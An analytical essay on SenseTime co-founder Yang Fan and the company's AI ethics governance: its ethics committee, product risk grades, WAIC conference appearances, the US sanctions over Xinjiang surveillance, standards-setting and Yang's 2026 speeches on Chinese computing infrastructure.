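# Yang Fan's remarks on AI governance at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference

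## Yang Fan, SenseTime and the Shanghai conference

Yang Fan (杨帆) is a co-founder of SenseTime, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, and heads the part of it that builds and sells computing power. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai since 2018, is one of the main events where Chinese companies and officials discuss AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company rules and technical checks that steer how people build and use AI. Yang is an executive who sells AI, an adviser to government bodies and, since October 2025 at the latest, head of the Communist Party organisation inside SenseTime. How much his remarks prove depends on which of these roles he was speaking in and who organised the event.

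### Yang Fan's posts

According to *Directors and Senior Management*, a chapter of SenseTime's prospectus for its December 2021 share sale, Yang Fan earned two degrees in electronic engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He worked as a software engineer at Microsoft in China from 2006 to 2014, then joined SenseTime at its start. In 2021 he was 38 and a vice president in charge of strategic planning and corporate development. He was in senior management but not on the board, and SenseTime's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) does not list him as a director. He became one sometime between April 2024 and October 2025.

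SenseTime's *Overview of Corporate Governance* now lists Yang Fan as executive director and president of the SenseCore Business Group. SenseCore is the company's AI computing infrastructure, which consists of data centres and the software customers need to train and run AI models on them. He still held that post in 2026, when SenseTime reported his keynote speech on putting AI to commercial use. In a stock exchange filing, SenseTime also names him as a director of two affiliated companies, Shanghai Qianlun and Shanghai Shangchou, and as one of the individual shareholders in its contractual arrangements.

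Most of his posts outside SenseTime are with government bodies. He belongs to the AI expert pool of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and to a Ministry of Science and Technology expert group on social experiments with AI. He also chairs an alliance for AI computing power, which he helped to found to bring Chinese AI chips into use. SenseTime's *平衡发展的 AI 伦理观* (2021), a report on AI ethics and sustainability, dates the alliance to July 2021. The other founders included two standards and research institutes, three universities and the chipmakers Huawei, Cambricon and Enflame. SenseTime's ethics handbook, *商汤科技AI伦理与治理宣传手册* (2025), records that he became an adviser on governance to Shanghai's AI pilot zone in the same month.

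*Topic Speech Speaker* (2025), the Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration's speaker page for an intellectual property forum, also lists Yang as Party secretary of SenseTime, a post the company leaves out of his English biography. A Party secretary leads the Chinese Communist Party's organisation inside a workplace. The Party's constitution requires such an organisation wherever three or more full members work, and China's Company Law obliges companies to provide for its activities. In state-owned enterprises, the Party committee takes part in major decisions. In private companies, the Party's constitution gives the organisation the narrower task of carrying out Party policy, seeing that the company obeys the law, leading the trade union and the youth league, and promoting the "healthy development" of the business. How much real influence this brings varies a good deal from firm to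 firm.

When Yang Fan, as a Party secretary, talks about cooperation between companies and the state, he is talking about a relationship he has a duty to look after. The post does not make him a government official or prove that the Party drafts his speeches. The speaker page confirms the post only for October 2025, so it would be a mistake to assume he held it when he made his remarks in 2020 or 2021.

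Yang Fan is a common name in China, so a press report is evidence about the Yang Fan at SenseTime only if it also gives his company or title.

### SenseTime's business

Tang Xiao'ou, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, started SenseTime in 2014 with core members of his Multimedia Lab, according to *Business*, the chapter on operations in the company's prospectus. SenseTime worked on computer vision, software that interprets images and video, and became known for face recognition. It went on to lead the national working group that drafts China's face recognition standards. By its own account, it was the largest AI software company in Asia by revenue in 2020, with sales of 3.4 billion yuan and an operating loss of 1.8 billion.

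SenseTime's customers in mid-2021 included 119 cities. City administrators used its SenseFoundry platform to monitor public facilities and to spot traffic accidents, fires, road damage and illegal parking. Public authorities therefore bought SenseTime's products and also set the rules it worked under, which gives its executives a commercial reason to speak well of trust between companies and government. The company listed in Hong Kong on 30 December 2021, after US sanctions had delayed the share sale.

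SenseTime's business has since shifted. Its 2025 handbook lists three lines: generative AI, vision AI and a group of newer ventures. The company now develops large models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and image generators, under the name SenseNova. SenseCore's role has also grown. In 2021 SenseTime used it to produce its own models and had only begun to open it to customers. The company planned to expand that customer business with a large data centre in the Lingang district of Shanghai, due to start operating in early 2022. The centre's planned capacity was 3.74 exaFLOPS, or 3.74 billion billion calculations a second, which would bring the company's total to 4.91 exaFLOPS. Yang Fan runs this business, so he has more reason than most of his colleagues to talk in public about chips, data centres and the cost of computing.

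### The ethics committee

SenseTime set up its AI Ethics and Governance Committee in January 2020. The committee had six members, four senior managers and two outside academics, as SenseTime (2021) announced in a press release from Singapore. SenseTime calls the same body the "AI Ethics Council" in the prospectus.

The committee sets the company's ethical principles and policies and answers to the board of directors. *商汤科技AI伦理与治理前沿实践* (2022), SenseTime's report on its ethics work, lists six regular duties for the committee: planning strategy, reviewing products for ethical risk, training staff, building outside partnerships, helping to write standards and doing joint research. A secretariat, an expert advisory group and a working group do the daily work. The committee is a form of industry self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own rules, alone or through industry bodies.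 SenseTime gives the committee its power over products and could take it away.

The outside members matter for that reason. The board of directors or any two internal members can nominate them, according to SenseTime's web page *AI Ethics and Governance*. In its November 2021 report, SenseTime promised that outsiders would hold at least a third of the seats. It also said that an outside member could hold no other post in the company and have no tie that might interfere with independent judgement.

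It soon became unclear whether SenseTime met that second rule. The prospectus identifies the two academics as Ji Weidong, a former dean of the law school at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua. Xue Lan became an independent non-executive director of SenseTime on 7 December 2021, so the prospectus lists "one external advisor and one independent non-executive Director" where the November report had listed two external members. An independent director is supposed to be independent of management, but the role is still a company post, and on a plain reading of the November rule only Ji Weidong remained an outsider. SenseTime still counted two external members in its 2022 reports.

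Xue Lan also links the company to the state's work on AI governance. He has chaired the national expert committee on the governance of new-generation AI since 2019, and SenseTime's reports list him as head of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance. Yang Fan was a vice-president of that institute's cooperation committee from April 2021. A fairly small circle of people advise the government on AI rules, sit on SenseTime's committee and meet Yang Fan in other bodies.

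SenseTime's main publications do not show that Yang Fan ever chaired the committee. The December 2021 prospectus names no chair, and its biography of Yang Fan does not mention the committee. The November 2021 report lists him and Zhang Wang, another vice president, in its steering group, but gives neither a committee title. The earliest firm evidence of their committee roles is in SenseTime's *“平衡发展”的人工智能治理白皮书* (2022), a September 2022 white paper on "balanced development", the company's name for its ethical position. It lists Zhang Wang as chair and Yang Fan as an ordinary member (委员). Zhang Wang was still chair in the November 2022 report and signed the foreword to the December 2025 handbook as chair.

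Zhang Wang was chair by September 2022, and perhaps from the beginning. If Yang Fan ever held the position, it was between January 2020 and then. Yang Fan is listed before Zhang Wang in the 2021 steering group and after in the 2022 one, but this is weak evidence of a change of chair, since a co-founder would probably be listed first anyway. A press report that calls Yang Fan chair in 2020 or 2021 could be right, but one that calls him chair after 2022 would need explaining.

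The white paper is also one of the few places where SenseTime prints a statement on governance under Yang Fan's own name. He says the core requirement of AI ethics is to develop responsible AI, and that on governance and compliance companies should "think one step ahead and act one step ahead". The statement is short and appears beside a similar one from Zhang Wang. It places the initiative with companies, which fits Yang's membership of a voluntary ethics committee. He gives no example of what acting ahead would involve and does not say what should happen when a company fails to do so.

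### The conference and its forums

Central government bodies, including the National Development and Reform Commission and the ministries of science and of industry, host WAIC jointly with the Shanghai municipal government. The city has an interest in the conference both because it wants AI companies to settle there and because it regulates them. In 2022 it adopted an ordinance that puts high-risk AI products on a controlled list and relies on disclosure beforehand and control afterwards for the rest. *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news service 看看新闻Knews, presents the ordinance and the conference together as the city's contribution to AI governance.

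Since 2024 a high-level meeting on global AI governance has taken place alongside the conference, along with a series of governance forums. The 2024 meeting produced the Shanghai Declaration, a call for safe AI and a fuller system of governance. The agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization was signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. 潘 (2026), reporting for the newspaper *IT Times* in *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立，全球求解AI治理的“人机边界”*, calls it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. China promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and plans centres for AI applications with the regional blocs of Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. When company speakers addressed the conference in 2021, it was a trade event with ministers in attendance. By 2026 it had become part of Chinese foreign policy, and more was at stake in what anyone said there about governance.

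Companies also use the Shanghai conference for their own purposes. In its prospectus, SenseTime describes the event under "Marketing and Branding", next to trade events in Singapore and Dubai, as a place to show customers what its products can do. It has run exhibition stands there, including one in 2024 on AI ethics for the general public, and co-organised the conference's first sub-forum in Hong Kong. At the 2025 conference it signed a framework with Indonesia on AI ethics and education. It also holds its own forums there.

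At the company forum of July 2023, for example, SenseTime held a round table on AI ethics, according to its handbook. The four guests were the dean of Tsinghua's school of public policy, the founder of a Singapore institute called AIII, a finance executive from a Japanese insurer's Chinese subsidiary, and Ji Weidong. At least two of them were standing partners of SenseTime. Ji was the outside adviser to its ethics committee at the time of the listing, and he directs a research centre that the company set up with his university. The Singapore institute had founded an alliance for sustainable development with SenseTime the year before. The guests may well have spoken candidly, but they had not been invited to question the company critically.

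Governance forums draw on different people. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai prepared a report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (杨, 陈 and colleagues, 2026), for a forum on global governance and sustainable development at the 2026 conference. It covers the changing risks of superintelligence and the ethical response to them. Its lead author is Yang Qingfeng, not Yang Fan. The speakers whom 潘 quotes from that year's conference include a vice-minister of industry, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a UN environment official, a Cambodian telecoms official and several academics, but no company executives.

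A speech by Yang Fan at SenseTime's own forum would therefore be good evidence of the company's position. SenseTime picks the subject and the guests and often gives the press the text, so the wording is likely to be accurate and we can assume the company approved it. The speech would be much weaker evidence of how he answers an objection, or whether he accepts a rule that costs SenseTime money.

The hosts of an official panel choose the question, and regulators, rivals and foreign delegates may be in the room. Yang's remarks there would show how SenseTime wants the state to see it, and which company views the organisers were willing to have presented. A promise made in front of a regulator is also harder to drop than one made to customers. But an executive whose company sells to city governments has little to gain by criticising policy there, so agreement could reflect conviction or just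 politeness. Disagreement, or a specific request for a change in the rules, would be much stronger evidence of what he thinks.

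## Governance, self-regulation and trust in 2020 and 2021

No text of a governance speech by Yang Fan at the 2020 or 2021 conference has been found. His part in the debate in those years consisted of holding an advisory post in Shanghai and heading the steering group for two company reports. Those reports and the public statements of SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, set out the position of the company, where Yang was a senior manager. They are a fair guide to what he would have said in a speech, but they cannot show where he disagreed with the company.

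### Self-discipline in the 2020 white paper

SenseTime's first long statement on self-regulation was its 2020 white paper on sustainable AI, *AI 可持续发展白皮书*. Yang Fan is listed first on the paper's steering committee. He may have approved the wording, but we cannot quote it as his because SenseTime credits the writing to others, including Tian Feng, the head of its research institute.

The paper's principle of "responsibility and self-discipline" (负责自律), one of four, deals almost entirely with data. It makes the company that receives data directly from people responsible for the data's quality, security and use from collection onwards. People have a right to know when a company collects their biometric data, and to look it up, correct it or have it deleted. The company must explain the purpose, get consent and offer an alternative to anyone who refuses. It may collect only what the authorised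 service needs and may not share or trade personal information with third parties.

These were demanding promises for a face recognition company, and SenseTime made them before China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. But the same passage also gives companies a "mission" to develop the commercial value of the data people have authorised them to use. The white paper does not say which takes priority when the duty and the mission conflict.

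It is also vague about enforcement. An AI safety committee and a data security department were to monitor compliance within SenseTime. The company also proposed an alliance of companies and universities, called AI Shared Future, whose members would follow the same principles of self-discipline. The chapter on the alliance tells prospective members that they will find new business opportunities and stay in line with government policy. It has no procedure for investigating complaints or expelling members, and it leaves the founding members to be announced later. Such an alliance could spread good habits among firms that already want them, but it would do little to restrain a firm that profits from breaking the rules.

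Self-discipline in this sense was not meant to replace the state. The white paper matches SenseTime's measures to each of the eight governance principles that China's national expert committee, chaired by Xue Lan, issued in 2019. Under "shared responsibility", which calls for self-discipline by developers, the company cites its leadership of the national working group on face recognition standards. SenseTime was therefore promising to follow rules that it was helping to write. Writing standards takes people who understand the technology, but a company in that position also has a strong reason to prefer a standard its own products already meet.

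The paper's clearest example of holding a technology back comes from another company, OpenAI, which it praises for publishing only a reduced version of its language model GPT-2 to prevent malicious use. The example was already out of date, because OpenAI had released the full model in November 2019.

### July 2021: the conference and the advisory post

The most promising lead to a speech by Yang Fan is a SenseTime article entitled "AI Governance in a New Era: SenseTime's Answer Is Development". According to the one-line summary on SenseTime's ethics page, the company shared its thinking on governance and industrial development at WAIC 2021. The summary does not name a speaker. An older company page, *Ethical and Responsible AI*, has an entry dated 10 July 2021 that seems to refer to the same article, but it does not name a speaker either.

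Xu Li is the most likely source. On 9 July he spoke about governance in very similar terms at SenseTime's own forum, themed "AI+: Ecosystem". According to SenseTime's press release, he committed the company to a "development-oriented" principle of AI ethics that balances the aims of making AI sustainable, human-centric and controllable. He added that AI should be inclusive, so that it advances society as a whole. But the conference also had a separate governance forum, and the article could have drawn on a colleague's talk there, possibly Yang Fan's. It is safer to attribute the answer "development" to the company than to Yang.

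Xu Li made his remarks in a dialogue with Xue Lan about how to balance innovation and ethics. Xue Lan called for countries to cooperate more closely on regulating AI to ensure that it developed safely and responsibly. SenseTime's 2025 handbook captions a photograph of the two men with the line that ethical governance gives AI "greater room for innovation". This is closer to Xu Li's point than to Xue Lan's, because Xue was talking about rules that governments would agree on, which might well reduce a company's room to innovate.

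The press release reports no disagreement between them. Five months later Xue Lan was on SenseTime's board, and the company's prospectus lists him as chair of its corporate governance committee. SenseTime's November 2021 report ends with his praise for its governance work. The exchange is therefore poor evidence that SenseTime's position had withstood a challenge.

In the same month, Yang Fan took up an advisory post in the governance working group of the expert advisory committee for Shanghai's national AI pilot zone. The Ministry of Science and Technology has approved such zones since 2019 so that cities can test uses of AI and policies for it. Such a committee can recommend rules, but only the city and the ministry can make them.

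SenseTime records the appointment with a photograph and does not describe the duties. A company adviser can normally tell officials what a proposed check would cost and whether it is technically possible, which they would struggle to find out on their own. He also hears early which rules are under discussion. Both advising officials and hearing about rules early were valuable to a company that sold software to city governments. The handbook lists the post alongside SenseTime's research partnerships with two universities, which suggests that the company saw it as part of building a network. Someone in Shanghai's pilot zone evidently wanted SenseTime's view on governance, but we cannot tell what Yang Fan advised or whether anyone acted on it.

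### Development as the greatest responsibility

In November 2021 SenseTime made its fullest argument for development in the report on "balanced development". A heading in the report calls the right to development "the greatest social responsibility and human right". In support, SenseTime cites the United Nations' recognition of development as an inalienable right and credits China with lifting 850 million people out of poverty. It calls science and technology the "golden key" to further development, and reasons that a company that spreads AI is therefore doing its largest duty to society. It concludes that governance should "promote development and guard the bottom line" (促进发展、保障底线), not eliminate a leading technology.

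This is partly right, because delaying a useful tool can also hurt people. The report describes a hospital in Qingdao that had to examine 120 people returning to work during the Covid-19 epidemic. Using SenseTime's software for reading lung scans, its doctors issued all the reports in twenty minutes. A review that delayed the software by six months would have done harm, and a regulator ought to count that harm.

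The appeal to the United Nations is weaker. The report dates the Declaration on the Right to Development to a 2019 Human Rights Council resolution, but the General Assembly adopted it in 1986. More importantly, the declaration treats all human rights as indivisible and calls on states to remove obstacles to development that arise from failures to respect civil and political rights. It does not support ranking development above privacy or freedom from discrimination.

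The report also argues that people need not fully understand a technology before using it. Chemists first synthesised aspirin in 1897, and nobody could explain how it worked until 1971, but it saved lives throughout that time. On this view, machine learning is similar because it is "very easy" to judge whether an AI system's results are good or bad.

I think this last step fails even for aspirin. Doctors gave it to children for most of the 20th century before health authorities began warning in the 1980s that it was linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. Harm from AI can be even harder to see. If a face recognition system wrongly flags someone, that person may never find out, and the customer who bought the system may have no reason to check.

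The phrase "guard the bottom line" implies that growth has limits, but the report does not specify those limits or who decides whether a product has exceeded them. The best evidence that SenseTime sometimes put ethics first is its statement that it reviewed every new product proposal and rejected 10% on ethical grounds. If that is accurate, the review had a real effect. But the report does not give the number of proposals or describe any rejected product, so a reader cannot tell whether SenseTime turned down profitable work or only ideas with little demand. The report lists its own verification by an outside firm, BV, as still planned.

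SenseTime uses "controllable technology", one of its three ethical principles, in two senses, so it is not always clear who is supposed to be in control. In the opening chapter it means that humans control AI and bear responsibility for it. In the chapter on practice, SenseTime writes that the term refers even more to China's independent control of core technology. The chapter then presents the company's work with Chinese chipmakers, including the computing alliance that Yang Fan chairs, as an example of ethics in action. SenseTime launched the alliance on the day of its conference forum. Securing a supply of chips does not help a person contest a decision made by an AI system, though it may be sensible policy.

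### Xinjiang and the question of trust

The main objection to SenseTime's language of trust concerns its alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime on its Entity List, which stops American firms from exporting to listed companies without a licence. The department said SenseTime and 27 other Chinese organisations were implicated in a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

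The US Treasury then banned American investment in SenseTime's shares on 10 December 2021. It said that a SenseTime subsidiary in Shenzhen had developed face recognition software that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. According to the Treasury, the subsidiary had highlighted in patent applications its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses or masks. SenseTime rejected the accusations as unfounded and said they reflected a fundamental misperception of the company. It also said it regretted being caught in the middle of geopolitical tension.

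The company had some grounds for the last complaint. The United States was in a trade and technology dispute with China, and US officials can impose sanctions without first proving their case in court. But that does not answer the specific point about the patents. In its November report, SenseTime had named ethnic minorities among the groups whose basic rights AI should protect. If the Treasury was right, SenseTime had applied to patent the sort of tool this promise would rule out, though perhaps before making the promise.

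The same report calls ethics the cornerstone of customers' trust. In surveillance, the customer is usually a public authority, which may have excellent reasons to trust its supplier even when the people being filmed have none. SenseTime's safeguards of 2020 and 2021 did little to give those people a reason to trust it. Outsiders advised its ethics committee, but the company published no review of a named security product that would let anyone test its denial.

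Yang Fan oversaw the large-scale commercial rollout of SenseTime's identity verification and security businesses, according to the Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration's speaker page. The page gives no dates and does not connect him with any project in Xinjiang. But an executive with that experience could have explained what the ethics rules required of a security customer, and whether the company had ever refused one.

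### Press coverage

Chinese readers could learn little about such questions from coverage of the conferences. The longest press treatment of company governance, in the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2020), features Yin Qi, the chief executive of Megvii, a rival face recognition company. Yin told the 2020 conference that Megvii had set up China's first corporate AI governance committee in July 2019. He called conflicts between AI, ethics and law "time bombs" that could destroy a company that failed to remove them.

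Yin acknowledged more frankly than SenseTime did in its reports that the technology came before the rules. He said that when Megvii brought face recognition into finance five years earlier, there were no industry standards or laws to follow, so the company chose to "govern while developing" (边发展边治理). He also asked for national standards on how companies price and exchange data. The magazine quoted him at length, then turned to the American investor Stephen Schwarzman, and included no critic alongside either man.

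In 2021 the news outlets led with officials and inventions. Kankanews (2021), a Shanghai news site, opened its report with Li Qiang, then the city's Party secretary, who wanted AI to drive Shanghai's digital transformation. He also called for better coordination of "development and security", a phrase that leaves open the same question as SenseTime's "bottom line". Zhou Lin, Dong Xue and Gong Wen (2021), reporting for the state news agency Xinhua, described the event as a conference on shared governance and then turned to chips and a brain implant tested on mice.

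In its own review, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2021) counted 108 forums and placed the governance forum among the ten most popular. The fullest account of what SenseTime said about ethics is the company's own press release, which covers the launch of its computing infrastructure before ethics and quotes no critics.

SenseTime's formula was also widely shared in the industry by then. The Internet Governance Forum's *OF #5 Development and Rule-Making on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is the transcript of a session that China's internet regulator helped to organise at a United Nations meeting in December 2021. Zhang Hui, Megvii's head of AI governance research, called for attention to "both development and supervision" and said that companies were developing their own self-discipline alongside new laws such as the one on personal information. Megvii had also been on the American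 list since 2019. If a report turns up in which Yang Fan says that governance should serve development, it will mostly confirm that he shared the industry's standard position.

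## Company rules, other speakers and Yang Fan on computing, 2022 to 2026

From 2022, SenseTime had regular spokespeople on AI governance, and Yang Fan seldom filled that role. Tian Feng, the head of its research institute, presented its ethics reports. Zhang Wang, by then chair of the ethics committee, signed its agreements and represented it on standards bodies. The speeches by Yang that the press covered in detail were about computing power.

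### The 2022 white paper

Tian Feng presented the white paper on "balanced development" at the conference in September 2022. According to SenseTime's announcement (2022), he argued that companies now had to prove through technical tests that they followed their principles. His colleague Gong Chao spoke on a panel about governance and sustainable development. Xu Li was the only SenseTime executive on the company's published speaker list for its own forum that year. Yang Fan may have spoken elsewhere at the conference, but his known contribution is the "one step ahead" statement printed in the white paper.

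In the white paper, SenseTime (2022) ranks the results of governance on four levels. A usable system does the job its setting requires. A reliable one is also secure and robust enough to keep doing it. A controllable system protects people's autonomy and rights and leaves humans in charge, and a trustworthy one is designed and used in line with human values and ethics. Engineers can test the lower levels fairly well, but whether a system is trustworthy depends on whose values count. A camera network that tracked a religious minority accurately and resisted hackers would be usable and reliable, and its operators might well call it controllable too.

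In the white paper, SenseTime also asks governments to leave industry a fairly relaxed environment and to give people who do governance work a larger role in making policy. Xu Li adds that governance may hold AI back if it comes too early, and may bring disaster and higher costs if it comes too late. Together with Yang's "one step", this amounts to asking that companies move first and the state hold back for a while. That is reasonable where a technology changes faster than the law, but in the meantime only the company judges whether it has moved far enough.

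SenseTime is less convincing when it complains that users mistake temporary technical faults for lasting governance problems. Its example is a newly installed system that recognises people poorly, which some users take for algorithmic discrimination. Some users surely do make this mistake. But if the system fails more often for one group than for others, it harms that group from the first day, whether or not engineers fix the fault later.

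### Risk grades and product reviews

SenseTime grades every AI product by its ethical risk. The grade depends on how the product affects the safety of the final product, personal rights, fair competition, public safety and the environment.

| Grade | Products that fall under it |
|---|---|
| E0, no risk | No machine learning and no AI function |
| E1, low risk | No obvious effect on any of the five |
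| E2, medium risk | An indirect or potentially important effect |
| E3, high risk | A direct bearing on them |
| E4, prohibited | Products that break the law or depart from SenseTime's ethical principles |

SenseTime stops only E4 products. It can sell an E3 product that directly affects people's rights if the product passes review. Whether it stops a lawful but harmful product depends on how it interprets its own principles. To make that interpretation less arbitrary, SenseTime broke its three principles down into 11 categories, such as privacy and freedom from bias, and 36 finer indicators.

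SenseTime's 2025 handbook divides the review into three stages. For example, a team might propose ShopWatch, an invented product that compares the faces of supermarket customers with photographs of people the shop has caught stealing. At the design stage, the team opens a ticket on an internal platform and fills in a questionnaire. The ethics reviewers then assign a grade. ShopWatch would probably get E3, and the reviewers would send the team a list of points to satisfy during development. If the team had also wanted to sort customers by ethnicity, the reviewers ought to choose E4, and the team would have to redesign or drop the product.

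Before release, the team addresses the points on the list. For ShopWatch, these might include how often the software matches an innocent customer, whether that rate differs between groups, and whether a guard must compare the two faces before acting. The reviewers approve the release or send the product back for changes and a second review.

After the sale, the reviewers follow up on all E3 products and some E2 products. They can ask for documents and help interviewing customers and users, and the team has to correct any problem they find. SenseTime says in the 2022 white paper that its reviewers can also take an existing product off the market.

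The follow-up is the stage most likely to miss something. ShopWatch's customer is the supermarket and its users are the guards, so a shopper whom the software wrongly marks as a thief is neither a customer nor a user. SenseTime prints contact details for the committee's secretariat in the handbook but describes no complaints procedure for such shoppers.

Outsiders can read the definitions of the grades and the steps of the review but can't see how reviewers apply them, because SenseTime's ethics reports from 2022 to 2025 don't give the grade of any named product or the number of products in each grade. The white paper's one case study of ethical design is a chess robot for children. SenseTime praises the robot's millimetre precision and 26 levels of play, but doesn't give its risk grade or say what happens to the images its vision system takes. The company's aims for 2026 and 2027 include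 publishing a report on its ethics reviews.

### SenseTrust and the tests of 2023

SenseTime's July 2023 ethics report was about generative AI. Tian Feng signed the opening letter and wrote the report with Hu Zhengkun, who led the company's research on ethics and governance. Yang Fan sat on the editorial board, which suggests he had standing in the company, but no passage is credited to him. What he said at the 2023 and 2024 conferences is not established.

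The report introduced SenseTrust, a set of governance tools that SenseTime compares to a fuse in an electrical circuit. Some of the tools mask faces and number plates in data, or check training data for tampering. Others attack a model to find its weak points and filter out suspicious inputs once it is in use. A third group detects forged images and adds hidden watermarks to generated content. SenseTime said more than ten banks were using the forgery detection. The company planned to offer some governance services to the industry for free.

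SenseTime reports that the detector is more than 99% accurate on mainstream test sets. Suppose a bank checks a million faces, of which 100 are forged, and the detector is right 99% of the time on both real and forged faces. It would catch 99 forgeries and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The tool could still be useful, since staff can make a second check, but the bank needs to know the separate error rates for real and forged faces, which SenseTime's report does not give.

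The company also tested its own generative models. Testers reworded questions to its chatbot, SenseChat, to see whether the answers stayed consistent, and tried to get it to reveal private information. The safety category covered political sensitivity and ethical sensitivity. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so in this part of the tests a model counts as safer if it avoids forbidden political subjects, which is closer to complying with censorship than to protecting the user.

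SenseTime says its models handled risk rather well compared with their main rivals, but it discloses the results only to parties it selects, for security reasons. This is partly reasonable, because a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. Overall scores for each kind of test would reveal much less and would let readers judge the comparison.

The report closes by replying to the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause on giant AI experiments and warned of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. SenseTime applies the phrase partly to regulators, arguing that governance must also avoid such a race. It asks policymakers to concentrate on risks that have already occurred or been observed in practice, such as breaches of privacy and copyright. This would keep rules close to the evidence, but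 it would also delay action on the harms that worried many of the letter's supporters, which could be hard to reverse by the time anyone observes them.

### Two kinds of agreement in 2025

By 2025, the division of labour was clear from the programme of SenseTime's own conference forum. The agenda that SenseTime (2025) published for 27 July listed Zhang Wang as signing the framework with Indonesia in a five-minute slot that also included a talk by the Indonesian vice-minister Stella Christie. An hour later, it listed Yang Fan at a three-minute signing with Huawei to develop models for its Ascend chips. The two round tables were about large models and models for robots.

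SenseTime calls the Indonesian framework a landmark in cooperation between a company and a foreign state, but does not give its terms in the handbook or on the agenda. The head of SenseTime's Asia-Pacific business signed it alongside Zhang Wang. An ethics agreement can provide training that officials and teachers need, and it can also open a market for the company, but outsiders can't tell how much this one does of each without seeing the terms.

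Two days later Yang took part in another signing, with the district government of Chenghai in Guangdong province, a centre of the Chinese toy industry. The plan, according to SenseTime's *Industry-Specific Large Model Benchmarks Accelerate AI Integration into Key Sectors* (2025), was to build an industrial base for "AI + Toys", with three centres and ten innovation platforms. The platforms cover areas such as materials, staff training, investment and marketing, but none is for child safety or the privacy of children's conversations with toys. SenseTime's product review may deal with both, but the announcement does not mention that review. The signing would have been an especially good occasion for Yang to explain what acting "one step" ahead means.

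He kept to the same subject elsewhere. At SenseTime's technology day in 2025, he promised customers a more flexible and reliable SenseCore at a better price (ijiwei, 2025). In an undated white paper on AI infrastructure from SenseTime and two industry alliances, he says that cheaper and more efficient infrastructure would give more people access to AI. Access is part of governance, but he does not mention there that cheaper computing also helps people who want to misuse AI.

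In October 2025 Yang spoke at the Shanghai International Intellectual Property Forum. He may well have discussed rules there, since it was an official event on a legal subject. The Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration published his biography but no title or summary of the talk.

### Certification and standards

SenseTime worked formally with the state on governance mainly through Zhang Wang and the ethics committee. In January 2025 the committee passed a pilot certification for science and technology ethics committees, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and the State Administration for Market Regulation had launched together. The certificate covers the committee's management system. Certification of this type normally establishes that an organisation has rules, assigns responsibilities and keeps records. It is evidence that SenseTime's committee functions, but not that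 it made the right decision about any particular product.

The company's role in writing standards grew over the same years. By November 2022, it had in six months joined work on more than a dozen Chinese and international standards for AI ethics. In January 2024, it became deputy head of the ethics working group of China's AI industry alliance. Zhang Wang joined the industry ministry's technical committee on AI standards in December 2024, and in June 2025 became joint leader of the governance group in the national body that coordinates AI standards.

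The argument for giving companies such seats is that they have technical knowledge officials need. If officials want generated images to carry a hidden watermark, for example, they need to know whether it survives cropping and compression, how much information it can hold and what it costs. SenseTime, which has built such a system, reports that it can recover more than 99% of its watermarks after this kind of interference, with room for 256 bits of information. A rule written without this knowledge could require something impossible or allow a mark that anyone can remove in seconds.

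The objection is that SenseTime already had a conflict of interest over face recognition standards. This could become serious in the case of bias, because the company has complained that users confuse early recognition errors with discrimination. If a standard adopted that view, a system could perform worse for one group and still pass, as long as its maker called the problem temporary. A long list of required tests could also hurt smaller companies, since it is easier to meet for a firm that already owns the testing tools.

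SenseTime cannot dictate a national standard, because rival firms and state institutes also work on the drafts. Their involvement gives some protection against a rule written for one company's product, but much less where the whole industry has the same interest, as it does in a lenient definition of bias. China publishes draft national standards for comment, so outsiders can examine the text, though not the bargaining behind it. On balance, the companies' practical knowledge is worth having. The sensible remedy is to bring in people who have to live with the systems and to have someone other than a supplier lead the work on the rules that protect those people.

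### July 2026: chips and dependence

Yang Fan gave two speeches at SenseTime forums during the 2026 conference, the first on 18 July at the company's forum on foundation models. According to the newspaper Securities Times, he said there that replacing foreign technology required coordination along the whole chain, from chips and components to data centres and applications. He said Chinese AI infrastructure was ready for large-scale commercial use because demand for computing was growing very rapidly, industry was catching up with consumers in its use of AI, and Chinese chips were maturing quickly.

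He also presented the "Galaxy Plan", a programme to build up Chinese computing. Nearly 20 partners had joined, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Lin-gang companies showcase latest innovations at WAIC* (2026). The plan calls for five clusters of at least ten thousand Chinese AI chips each, a centre to run AI services, joint research in ten technical areas and support for 200 start-ups.

The next day he spoke at a forum, hosted by his own business group, on infrastructure for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He said that over the next five years, replacing foreign technology would mean rebuilding "the whole upstream hardware ecosystem", not just replacing GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He said this would give the industry new room to grow. The quotation comes from 网易智能's *WAIC｜商汤大装置杨帆：未来5年，AI 基础设施生态系统将重构* (2026), a report by the AI channel of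 the Chinese internet company NetEase.

The idea was common that week. Chen (2026) reports in *From Single Cards to Full Systems* that a vice-president of the chip company T-Head also said the breakthrough would come from a full computing system and not from "one or two chips". The idea is also prudent for a company under American sanctions, since a Chinese chip is of limited use if its memory, networking or software still depends on a foreign supplier.

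NetEase's report of the speech goes on to give several performance figures:

- SenseCore processed 2.42 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models read and produce, and companies often charge for AI by the token.
- SenseTime expected its service volume to grow 25-fold over 2026.
- It had raised the utilisation of mainstream Chinese chips by 85% to 152%. Utilisation here means the share of a chip's theoretical capacity that does useful work for a model.
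- The cost performance of its system in running models was 1.25 times that of Nvidia's H series.

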